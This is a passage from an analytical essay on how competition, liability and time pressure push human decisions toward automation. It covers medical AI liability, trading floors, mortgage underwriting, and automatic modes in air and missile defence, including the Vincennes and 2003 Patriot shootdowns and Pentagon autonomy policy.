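Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible when AI causes harm. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to bear the responsibility, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Patients can already try to sue the developer for a defective product, sometimes without proving carelessness. But Froomkin and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether diagnostic AI is a product or a service. It is also unclear whether a wrong diagnosis counts as a defect, since even a very good system misdiagnoses some patients.

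Making developers pay could increase the pressure on doctors to follow the machine. If the developer covers most claims in which the doctor followed the AI, the doctor's own chance of losing such a claim falls, and so does the threshold for following. The table uses the simple version of the formula, with invented numbers:

| Who pays | f for the doctor | d for the doctor | The doctor is safer following if the AI's chance of being right is above |
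|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor pays in both cases | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |
| The developer pays most claims in which the doctor followed the AI | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12.5% |
| The law protects doctors who recorded good reasons for departing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| A public fund pays all claims | 0 | 0 | No legal push either way |

Developers would have a strong reason to reduce errors, which doctors can do little about. They would also have a reason to write contracts requiring doctors to confirm every result, so they could blame the doctors later.

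Hospitals are in a better position to improve the review. A hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads and whether the AI's answer appears first, so if it has to pay for missed errors, it has a reason to allow enough time. But a hospital can also add up what its doctors' overrides cost. If overrides lead to more lost claims than they prevent, managers will discourage them, and managers can do this much more effectively than the distant threat of a lawsuit can.

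Berz suggests that a no-fault scheme might suit cases where nobody can trace the error to a doctor, hospital or developer. The patient would receive compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Doctors would no longer have a legal reason to prefer the machine's answer to their own, but they would also lose a legal reason to be careful. Regulators or employers would then have to deal with careless doctors.

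Protecting doctors who depart from AI for recorded reasons would address the imbalance most directly, and the double-reading experiment suggests that jurors already provide some of this protection. But if the AI is more accurate, most of the protected overrides may be mistakes, so a legislature might limit the protection to doctors with a good record when overruling the AI.

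## How competition displaced human traders and underwriters

Customers who find a firm's human decision-makers too slow or too expensive can go to another firm. According to premise 6, competition therefore penalises anyone who keeps a human making decisions when rivals don't, much as liability does. Under this pressure, floor traders in London and New York and mortgage underwriters across the United States lost most of their decisions to computers between the mid-1990s and the late 2000s, although no law required anyone to replace them.

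### What traders and underwriters decided

A floor broker carried clients' orders to the place where a stock traded and decided when and how much to buy. Placing a large buy order all at once pushes up the price, so a good broker bought in small amounts through the day. A market maker stood ready to buy or sell at any moment and decided what price to quote for each. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, was the market maker's income and the customer's cost. A mortgage underwriter read an application and decided whether the borrower would repay, and whether the house was worth enough to cover the loan if they didn't.

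| Decision | Who made it | What took it over |
|---|---|---|
| When to trade, and in what amounts | Floor broker | Programs that split up an order and time the pieces |
| What prices to quote | Market maker | Software that updates quotes as orders arrive |
| Which buyer trades with which seller | Market makers and the crowd on the floor | A computer that matches orders |
| Whether to lend | Mortgage underwriter | A statistical model that scores the application |

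The last row describes the kind of prediction Meehl studied. Matching buyers and sellers takes barely any judgment, and it was the first trading decision that machines took over.

### How Bund futures left London

A Bund future is a contract to buy or sell German government bonds at a set price on a later date. In the 1990s most of its trading took place at the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE), where traders stood in a pit and shouted prices, a method called open outcry. In 1990 a group of German banks founded a rival in Frankfurt, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), where a computer matched orders that traders entered on screens. The DTB later became part of Eurex.

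Most of the market shares below come from Pirrong (2005), *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*. The May 1998 figures come from monthly volumes reported in Callaway (1998), *Futures traders silenced by German rival*.

| Date | London floor | Frankfurt computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 76% | 24% |
| January 1997 | about 65% | about 35% |
| December 1997 | about 60% | about 40% |
| May 1998 | 17% | 83% |
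| July 1998 | under 5% | over 95% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

On 5 June 1998, traders in London's Bund pit stopped work and bowed their heads for a moment's silence (Callaway, 1998, *Battle of the bourses*).

The floor held on for years because traders prefer a market with many buyers and sellers, where it is easier to trade without moving the price. DTB eroded this advantage by making itself easier to reach and cheaper to use. It offered screens in London from March 1996, and a year later American regulators let it install them in the United States. In January 1998 it capped each customer's total trading fees, so medium and large customers paid no fee on extra trades. Its market share rose by 17 percentage points that month. LIFFE didn't cut its own fees until late March, when most traders had already left and the rest had a new reason to follow them.

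London's spreads were slightly narrower than Frankfurt's until the spring of 1998, by which time most of the business had moved to Frankfurt. By November 1997 a large trade shifted the price by the same amount on both exchanges, and by March it shifted the price clearly less in Frankfurt. But handling a trade in the pit cost about three times as much as handling it by computer. Pirrong estimates that cost differences of around 3 per cent were enough to move the whole market to the cheaper exchange.

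So premise 6 doesn't need premise 1. DTB's computer in Frankfurt beat LIFFE's pit because it was cheaper, though it was not clearly better at finding a fair price. An AI that decides only as well as a human could displace the human in the same way. But being cheaper wasn't enough for DTB. The German banks had sent it their business for seven years while most London and American orders went to LIFFE, and Pirrong doubts that DTB would have won without them.

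People trading on DTB's screens still decided what to buy and sell. The floor traders lost the work of quoting prices and finding someone to trade with. Programs that choose the trades spread later.

### The New York floor and Regulation NMS

The New York Stock Exchange had something close to a reservation rule. Hendershott and Moulton (2007) explain in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* that a market maker, whom the exchange called a specialist, had to execute each trade by hand. In 2000 the exchange began letting computers execute orders of up to 1,099 shares, and from October 2006, under a system called the Hybrid Market, it raised the limit to a million. The floor's share of the exchange's trading fell from 70 per cent in 1990–91 to 55 per cent in 1997, a little over 20 per cent in mid-2006 and under 10 per cent a year later.

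Customers got faster trades but not always cheaper ones. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that the Hybrid Market cut the time to execute an order from 10 seconds to less than one and made prices more efficient, but widened spreads. People who meet every day on a floor can refuse favours to a colleague who exploits them. A market maker facing anonymous orders can't, and quotes a wider spread as insurance against traders who know more. An older comparison, *Automated Versus Floor Trading*, had found that trading cost 0.14 per cent more on the automated Paris exchange than on New York's floor. Automation did better at simply posting quotes. When software took that job over from specialists in 2003, spreads on large companies' shares narrowed, according to Hendershott, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*

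Rule changes, as well as competition, contributed to the trading floor's decline. Under an agreement from 1978, American exchanges were supposed to avoid trading a listed stock at a worse price than another exchange was displaying, whether that price came from a computer or a human specialist. If the best price was on the floor, a broker had to wait for a person to respond, and might lose both that price and the next best one on an electronic market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, describes this problem in *Regulation NMS* (2005). The new regulation didn't require exchanges to automate, but it let everyone ignore manual quotes by protecting only those that a computer would execute at once. A quote fails that test if a human can step in after an order arrives and determine what happens to it, as the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Issues Regulation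 NMS Adopting Release* explains.

The older agreement seems to have protected the floor quite well. It covered stocks listed on the NYSE but not those listed on Nasdaq. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trade-Through Rule*, written before the change, reports that Inet, the largest of the new electronic trading systems, handled about 25 per cent of trading in Nasdaq shares and 1 per cent in NYSE shares, although the technology was the same for both. Part of the gap must come from traders' habit of going where other traders are, which had also protected LIFFE.

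The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that after the change, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1 per cent in January 2005 to 25.1 per cent in October 2009, and calls the regulation an important reason the exchange automated. But the floor had already lost most of its business inside the exchange by the summer of 2006, before the Hybrid Market opened. The regulation can explain the last part of that decline and much of the exchange's loss of business to other electronic markets, but not why customers had been sending fewer orders to the floor since the early 1990s.

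No law displaced the floor traders, but a rule that bound every exchange had protected them, and the regulator ended that protection.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the 2005 protection too. Its *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026) argues that the rule has raised costs and complicated markets that are now automated and highly competitive. The public had until 17 August to comment, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), and an SEC official expects the rule to end in early 2027, according to Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026). Repeal would remove the advantage the rule gave automated quotes, but it is very unlikely to bring back the specialists, because firms have cut their floor staff and built their systems around trades that take a fraction of a second.

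### What the floor still added in 2020

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically. The floor reopened on 26 May with fewer people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). Researchers could therefore see how the same market worked with and without its remaining floor traders. Because markets were in turmoil that spring, the researchers compared NYSE stocks with stocks that had never depended on the floor.

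*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) found that spreads widened and prices became less accurate while the trading floor was shut. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent, according to the UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*. Roesch's explanation is that people on a floor pass on information that an electronic system doesn't carry, and that clients can let a broker use some discretion.

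The trading floor did harm at the end of the trading day, when the exchange sets each stock's closing price in a 4 p.m. auction. The exchange publishes estimates of the result beforehand. Ordinary traders had to submit their orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter or cancel orders until ten seconds before the close. *Vestigial Tails* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that the estimates improved while the floor was closed. Five minutes before the close, the exchange had matched 84 per cent of the auction's final volume, up from 56 per cent, and the gap between the estimated and final prices shrank by about 31 per cent. Both gains disappeared when the floor reopened.

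These results fit together if brokers' knowledge helps during the day but the privilege the exchange gives them does harm at the close. Hu and Murphy suggest that this privilege may partly subsidise the firms that keep people on the floor. It also earned the exchange an estimated $52 million to $101 million in extra fees in 2018.

The closing auction is the nearest thing in modern trading to a decision reserved for people, and it has lasted where there is little competition, since nearly everyone who wants a stock's closing price has to trade at the exchange that lists it. During ordinary hours, when customers could trade elsewhere, few seem to have missed the human traders while the floor was closed. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported in May 2020 that the closure had not significantly reduced the exchange's market share. Two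 months is a short test, but pricing that is a few per cent more accurate may be too small a benefit for most customers to notice, let alone pay for.

### Mortgage underwriting after 1995

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies chartered by the US Congress, buy mortgages from lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, the first automated underwriting system for home mortgages to use a statistical model, and Fannie Mae followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002 about two-thirds of American home mortgages went through one of these systems or a lender's own, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

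The savings were large enough to matter in a business where borrowers compare rates. According to Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002), a Fannie Mae study found that lenders who ran the software while the customer was applying saved about $1,300 a loan. On a loan of $130,000, a lender who kept to manual underwriting would have had to charge the borrower an extra 1 per cent of the loan amount or accept a lower profit. Fannie Mae was promoting its own software, so the true saving may have been smaller.

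The software also seems to have made better decisions. Gates, Perry and Zorn compared Loan Prospector with human underwriters in 2002 and found that it predicted default more accurately. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority Low-Income Applicants* reports that the software was also less discriminatory than traditional processing. Its greater accuracy led to more approvals, especially for borrowers whom lenders had served poorly.

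A more rigorous test of risk can let more people borrow. Suppose 100 applicants each have one serious flaw on their credit record, such as a missed debt payment, and 70 of them would repay reliably. An underwriter who can't tell which 70 will refuse all 100. A lender whose model can identify 60 of the 70 can approve those 60. Credit Slips notes that human underwriters often refused people over a single major flaw.

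Gates and Zorn were judging their employer's product, since both worked for Freddie Mac, according to the title page of *Automated Underwriting*, a follow-up draft by Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003). Freddie Mac could also see defaults only on approved loans. The comparison was made before the housing crash, so it doesn't show which method would have worked better when house prices fell.

Underwriting supports the erosion argument more fully than trading does, because the software was apparently both more accurate and cheaper than human underwriters. But two very large buyers of loans, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, drove the change. A lender needs to know whether one of them will take a loan, and could find out within minutes by using their software. No statute required lenders to use it, but those that didn't had to guess what their main customer wanted.

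The software took over the safe applications, which it was best at clearing quickly. Lenders still sent many doubtful ones to human underwriters.

Someone who applies online for a credit card or a small loan now often gets an automated decision in seconds, and a formula prices most car insurance. People still underwrite unusual risks, such as a satellite launch or a ship entering a war zone, because there are few past cases to build a model from, the parties negotiate the terms, and a week of an expert's time costs almost nothing compared with the sum insured. The lack of past cases is less of an obstacle for a language model that can read an engineering report than it was for a scoring formula, but an expert's time will cost little relative to the sum insured however good the model is.

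### A model of market share

A simple model shows how quickly a steady advantage adds up. Let A be the amount of business that automated firms do and H the amount done by firms that keep a human decider. The ratio A/H is the odds of the automated share. If automated firms gain on the others by a fixed proportion g each year, then

odds after t years = starting odds × (1 + g)^t

With 5 per cent of the market, automated firms start at odds of 1 to 19. They reach half the market when the odds are even, so

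t = ln 19 / ln(1 + g)

A yearly advantage of 20 per cent gets them there in about 16 years, and one of 50 per cent in about 7.

| Years | Automated share with a 20% advantage | Automated share with a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 29% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 15 | 45% | 96% |
| 20 | 67% | 99% |

The slow start is misleading because the competitive pressure stays the same from year 5 to year 20. In the 20 per cent case, human deciders still have 88 per cent of the market after five years, and a legislator could reasonably think they were in no danger.

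A rough test using Hendershott and Moulton's figures for the NYSE suggests that the advantage of bypassing the floor wasn't fixed. The odds that a trade bypassed the floor grew by about 11 per cent a year from 1991 to 1997 and about 20 per cent a year from 1999 to mid-2006, then more than doubled in the following year. At 11 per cent a year, the floor's share would have taken more than 20 years to fall from half to a tenth, but it took about eight and a half. The advantage grew when the exchange published more information to traders off the floor in 2002, and again when it lifted the limits on automatic trades.

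If we guess that software handled 5 per cent of mortgage loans in 1995, its rise to two-thirds by 2002 implies a yearly advantage of nearly 70 per cent. The model does not fit the Bund at all. DTB's odds rose by about a quarter during 1997 and then more than twentyfold in the first seven months of 1998, because each trader who left London gave the rest another reason to go. Most reserved decisions lack this feature. A patient, for example, gains nothing from using the same insurer as everyone else, so the slower curves are a better guide to those decisions.

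### Rules that bind every competitor

The advantage g exists only if some firms may drop the human and customers reward them for it. A law can remove the first condition. If every insurer in a state needs a licensed physician to deny a claim, none can undercut the others by doing without one, and the automated share stays at zero however good the software becomes. The agreement that made brokers wait for the NYSE's specialists worked a little like this, though it only stopped brokers from bypassing the NYSE's trading floor and didn't require anyone else to have a trading floor.

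Firms can still compete by reducing how much the human does. Suppose a physician costs an insurer $60 an hour. Reviewing a claim for 12 minutes costs $12, while approving the software's answer in 1.2 seconds, the average that ProPublica reported at Cigna, costs 2 cents. Over a million claims, the careful insurer spends $12 million and the careless one $20,000. Both obey the law, and the careless one can charge lower premiums. A rule that binds all rivals keeps the decision formally reserved for humans, but competition keeps reducing how much they actually decide unless the rule also limits caseloads or sets another minimum for every firm. Regulators then have to check compliance, because a firm that cheats gains the advantage the rule was meant to remove.

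Customers can also keep human deciders in business by paying for them. If a tenth of customers always pay for a human, the automated share levels off at 90 per cent. Clients of NYSE floor brokers can pay twice the normal auction fee or more, but they get extra minutes to change their orders as well as a human broker, and we don't know how many would pay for the broker alone. Many reserved decisions lack this protection because the people who want a human aren't the ones buying. Job applicants in Wang and colleagues' experiment strongly preferred a human decider, but employers choose the hiring system. Couriers have no say over how a delivery app decides to close their accounts, and the app's customers are unlikely to ask about it.

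### Whether business moves to places without the rule

Even when a rule binds every firm in one country, firms in another can take the business. The clearest case here of work crossing a border is Bund trading, which moved from London to the German exchange. The traders mostly stayed where they were, and people in London offices still did some of the trading. Pirrong reports that about 9 per cent of the German exchange's total volume came from Britain in the last quarter of 1997, and nearly 13 per cent in the next.

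No British law required open outcry. LIFFE chose to keep it, and by June 1998 it was planning its own electronic system. If a statute had forbidden that system, London would presumably have lost more business. Callaway noted at the time that LIFFE still dominated trading in short-term interest rates, which was harder to do on screens. A legal ban would have left that trading exposed to electronic competitors as soon as the screens improved.

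Governments had some control over the move. DTB needed permission from American regulators to put its terminals in the United States, and within seven months those terminals were bringing in 18 per cent of its Bund volume. A regulator that wants to protect a rule that reserves decisions for humans can refuse such permission, or give it only to foreign firms that follow the same rule. This works when the foreign firm needs access to the regulator's market, which is one reason rivalry between states over weapons is a harder problem.

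How far business can move depends on where the person affected has to be. A futures contract is the same in Frankfurt as in London, and nobody needs to be present. A meal delivery app with couriers in Madrid has to follow Spanish and EU law because the work is done there, even if its servers are in Texas. Local law also governs decisions about a patient in a Seattle hospital or a family applying for housing in Arkansas. Most of the decisions that legislators have lately reserved for humans are local in this way, so these rules are less likely to drive business abroad than similar rules in finance. The risk is much greater in businesses like marine insurance, where a shipowner in Hamburg can buy cover in London, Oslo or Singapore and pick whichever insurer answers first.

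## Air and missile defence, where there is little time for a human decision

In air and missile defence, the delay itself can defeat whoever insists on a human decision. A warship's crew may lose the ship if they take two minutes to decide about an incoming missile. Premise 6 therefore does not depend here on lawsuits, or on losing customers as an insurer might by taking a week to answer.

### How long a ship's crew has

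A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first detect it is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, this is about 28 km. A missile flying a little slower than sound, at 290 metres a second, covers that distance in about 95 seconds. A supersonic one at 850 metres a second takes about 33.

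The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track, interceptors average 1,000 metres a second, and the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship. To allow for a second try, the crew also needs 5 seconds to see that the first interceptor missed, and then time for another to fly out.

| Seconds available | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
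|---|---|---|
| From radar horizon to ship | 95 | 33 |
| To decide, with one interceptor | 63 | 12 |
| To decide, with time for a second try | 50 | None |

To get a second try at the fast missile, the crew would have to launch the first interceptor about 7 seconds before the radar had established a track. Even a computer that decided instantly could not do that, so the ship would have to fire two interceptors at once or rely on one.

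A crew gets more time if it can see further. A radar aircraft at 8,000 m could detect the same missile from about 380 km away, which gives more than seven minutes' warning of the fast one. How much time a crew has therefore depends partly on what a navy buys and where it sends its aircraft.

The time available also depends on how many missiles arrive together, because an attacker can send more targets than the defence's operators can consider. If eight missiles come over the horizon at once, the 63 seconds shrink to about 8 for each missile, and the 12 seconds to 1.5. Real attacks can be far larger. The Conway Daily Sun describes how Hamas overwhelmed Israel's Iron Dome defences in October 2023 with many thousands of cheap rockets. An attack on that scale can also use up the interceptors, and faster decisions would not help with that.

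Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems from around the world. Several short-range ones reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time. But the crew's deadline depends on when the missile arrives, not on how fast the system can act. In the example above, people would have about a minute to consider a single slow missile.

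### Who approves what in each mode

Three American systems, Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, all have modes in which a person is in the loop and modes in which a person is only on the loop. Patriot is the Army's ground-based missile system, which shoots at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis is the Navy's combat system, which links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a last defence at short range.

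| System and mode | What a person approves | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Each engagement | It does not fire |
| Patriot, automatic | Switching the mode on | It fires |
| Aegis, with manual approval | Each engagement | It does not fire |
| Aegis, automatic | Rules for which targets to engage | It fires at targets that fit the rules |
| Phalanx, manual | Each engagement | It does not fire |
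| Phalanx, automatic | Switching the mode on | It fires at objects that fit its settings |

The crew selects the mode, under orders from a captain or a higher commander, and those orders can change greatly while the equipment stays the same. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that when the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. He explains that engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly, whereas Patriot operates in crowded skies. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast and complicated for a person to manage step by step. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode and kept using it.

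Official language can hide the difference between modes. Bode and Watts quote a British minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx gun. That could mean approving each engagement or just turning the gun on.

### The *Stark* and the *Vincennes*

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to Bode and Watts, the *Stark* had observed the jet for an hour and its captain had decided not to engage it. The crew therefore had plenty of time to think about the aircraft, but little once the missiles were in the air. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun, is designed for that moment, but the crew had left it on standby, so it never fired. Nobody can know whether it would have stopped both missiles if it had been active.

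The Navy then gave its captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport used by civilian and military planes. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire about four minutes after the plane appeared on the ship's radar. The Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts cite, called this extremely short, though it is more than twice as long as any time the table gives for the ship. Someone told the captain that the plane was descending towards the ship when Aegis showed it climbing, and no senior officer checked the altitude. The display may have been partly at fault. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one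 to a Navy jet that was landing on a carrier, and the captain did not know.

Flight 655 was shot down even though a human made the decision to fire, but the case is a poor argument for removing humans from such decisions. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so it could not have made the decision alone. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had the same radar data, rightly thought the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft, and held fire. A modern system that checked transponder codes and airline timetables might have prevented the disaster even if it could only advise the crew.

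An Iranian crew made a similar mistake in January 2020, when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran and killed 176 people. According to Iran's account, as Bode and Watts relate it, the operator tried to get approval from a superior, could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Requiring a superior's approval gives little protection if the operator can still fire when the call fails.

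### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, shot down two coalition aircraft and targeted a third, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the jet began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The soldiers sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen.

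The board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the airspace. The settings for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world, but the board thought they should have been based on what Iraq had.

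The soldiers had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the soldiers had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The American investigation found no negligence and led to no disciplinary action, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

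Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, to allow a second look before each shot. This arrangement failed on 2 April. Hawley explains that radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, searching for a missile that did not exist, hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

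*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official inquiry found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the published summary gave no further detail. The military took more than 20 months to release it (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley considers that unfair, because the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

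Hawley thought the underlying problem was the job the Army had given its crews. A general asked how to keep soldiers vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described the same difficulty in factories twenty years earlier, and Hawley had warned the Army about it in 1992. The Army had nonetheless cut crews' training after the Gulf War and given the job to less experienced people. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever formal powers the crew has. The Army has since taught crews to question the system, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that their training was still too short.

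The aftermath of the second shootdown is the best evidence here for premise 6. The Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition, so the delay harmed no one.

Patriot's automatic mode was faster than a person, though no better at telling a jet from a missile. A correct answer is useless after the missile arrives, so when time is short enough, a machine can be the better decider even if an unhurried expert would be more accurate. But the Tornado's crew died partly because soldiers who had a minute to decide had learned not to use it. An army's own training, as well as the enemy, can leave soldiers with too little time.

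Bode and Watts go further than Hawley, arguing that decades of using such systems have lowered the standard of human control that governments accept, without open debate. They say control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around them, and can question the machine's choice. These are sensible conditions, and Patriot's crews in 2003 lacked all of them to some degree. But we can't infer from the shootdowns how often automation makes matters worse overall, because Bode and Watts chose incidents that had ended in disaster. Navy crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and nearly hit another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to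 many problems, some of them systemic.

### The exception in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot.

People in the military have misunderstood the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the colonel "simply wrong". War on the Rocks points out that the policy directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

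It does reserve for people the decision to build and field an autonomous weapon, which it defines as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve a new weapon of this kind before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

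Some defensive weapons need no senior review at all. The main exception covers a weapon that meets all these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- It targets equipment rather than people.
- It defends an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.
- It is for intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks".

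These weapons must still go through testing and legal review, and be designed to allow for human judgment. The restriction to equipment does not always protect people. It could not have protected the Tornado's crew, because Patriot had classified their aircraft as a missile.

The exception has grown. The 2012 version covered manned installations and weapons on board the manned platform they were defending. The 2023 version adds networked defence, so the weapon no longer has to be on the platform it defends. It also adds a separate exception for supervised weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with no mention of time-critical or saturation attacks. Breaking Defense quotes the analyst Zachary Kallenborn as saying the change makes it easier to develop an armed robot. The original reason for the exception, that people would die if a crew took too long, does not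 apply when only a drone is at risk.

Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its waivers. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so it can rewrite it, although a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### Counter-drone systems and attack drones

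A supervised gun that protects a base from a swarm of drones already fits the exception. An attack by a single drone is often less time-critical than a missile attack. A crew that detects a small drone 3 km away, flying at 40 metres a second, has 75 seconds to respond, and much longer if the drone circles the base for an hour taking pictures. But if 50 drones attack together at that speed and distance, the crew has 1.5 seconds for each.

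Pressure to act faster has grown in 2026. In a memo of 28 September, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered faster approval of radio frequencies, safety reviews and software for counter-drone equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected version issued on 5 November, officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

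The orders, as Vincent reports them, concern buying and fielding equipment. They do not change who approves a shot, so they are not evidence that the exception has spread to new kinds of engagement. But they put pressure on the people who review weapons before soldiers use them. An official who refuses a request must now record the refusal as a risk, while no matching duty applies to approving an unsafe system. If a reviewer approves a poor system because of this pressure, the soldier supervising it will have to catch more mistakes.

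The exception covers only defence, so an attack drone that finds and attacks targets by itself needs senior review or a waiver. But a drone that steers itself to a target an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and needs neither.

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want that second kind. Both sides jam the radio links between pilots and drones, often in the last moments before a strike, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Manufacturers have responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has picked and flies the final stretch without a signal. A person still chooses the target, but can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. The pressure to automate here comes from losing contact, and it is harder to resist than pressure from a shortage of time, because extra time doesn't help a pilot who has lost the link.

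The next step would be a drone that picks a new target after losing contact. The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to prevent this. The 2023 text drops the sentence requiring this, but a drone designed to pick new targets this way would count as autonomous and need review. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for this work two months after Hegseth proposed the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

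Unlike a ship under fire, an attacker can usually wait. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a headquarters receives 1,000 suggested targets a day and can properly check 100, it can limit its strikes to those 100. This is a military disadvantage, especially if a missile launcher will have moved by evening, but it rarely means the headquarters will be destroyed in the next 30 seconds. The need to react quickly is therefore a much stronger argument for automatic defence than for automatic attack.

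### Deciding in advance

When nobody has time to decide each shot, someone can still decide beforehand when the machine may shoot. A captain might switch on automatic mode for 20 minutes while the ship passes a hostile coast, and only against objects flying towards the ship below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. Few airliners or friendly jets would fit that description. The captain can spend hours choosing these settings and ask other people to check them.

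War on the Rocks proposes dropping the term "loop" for this reason and placing human judgment in the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. This account describes Phalanx and Patriot's automatic mode fairly well. It also makes a rule reserving decisions for humans much easier to satisfy, because a single authorisation could cover many deaths.

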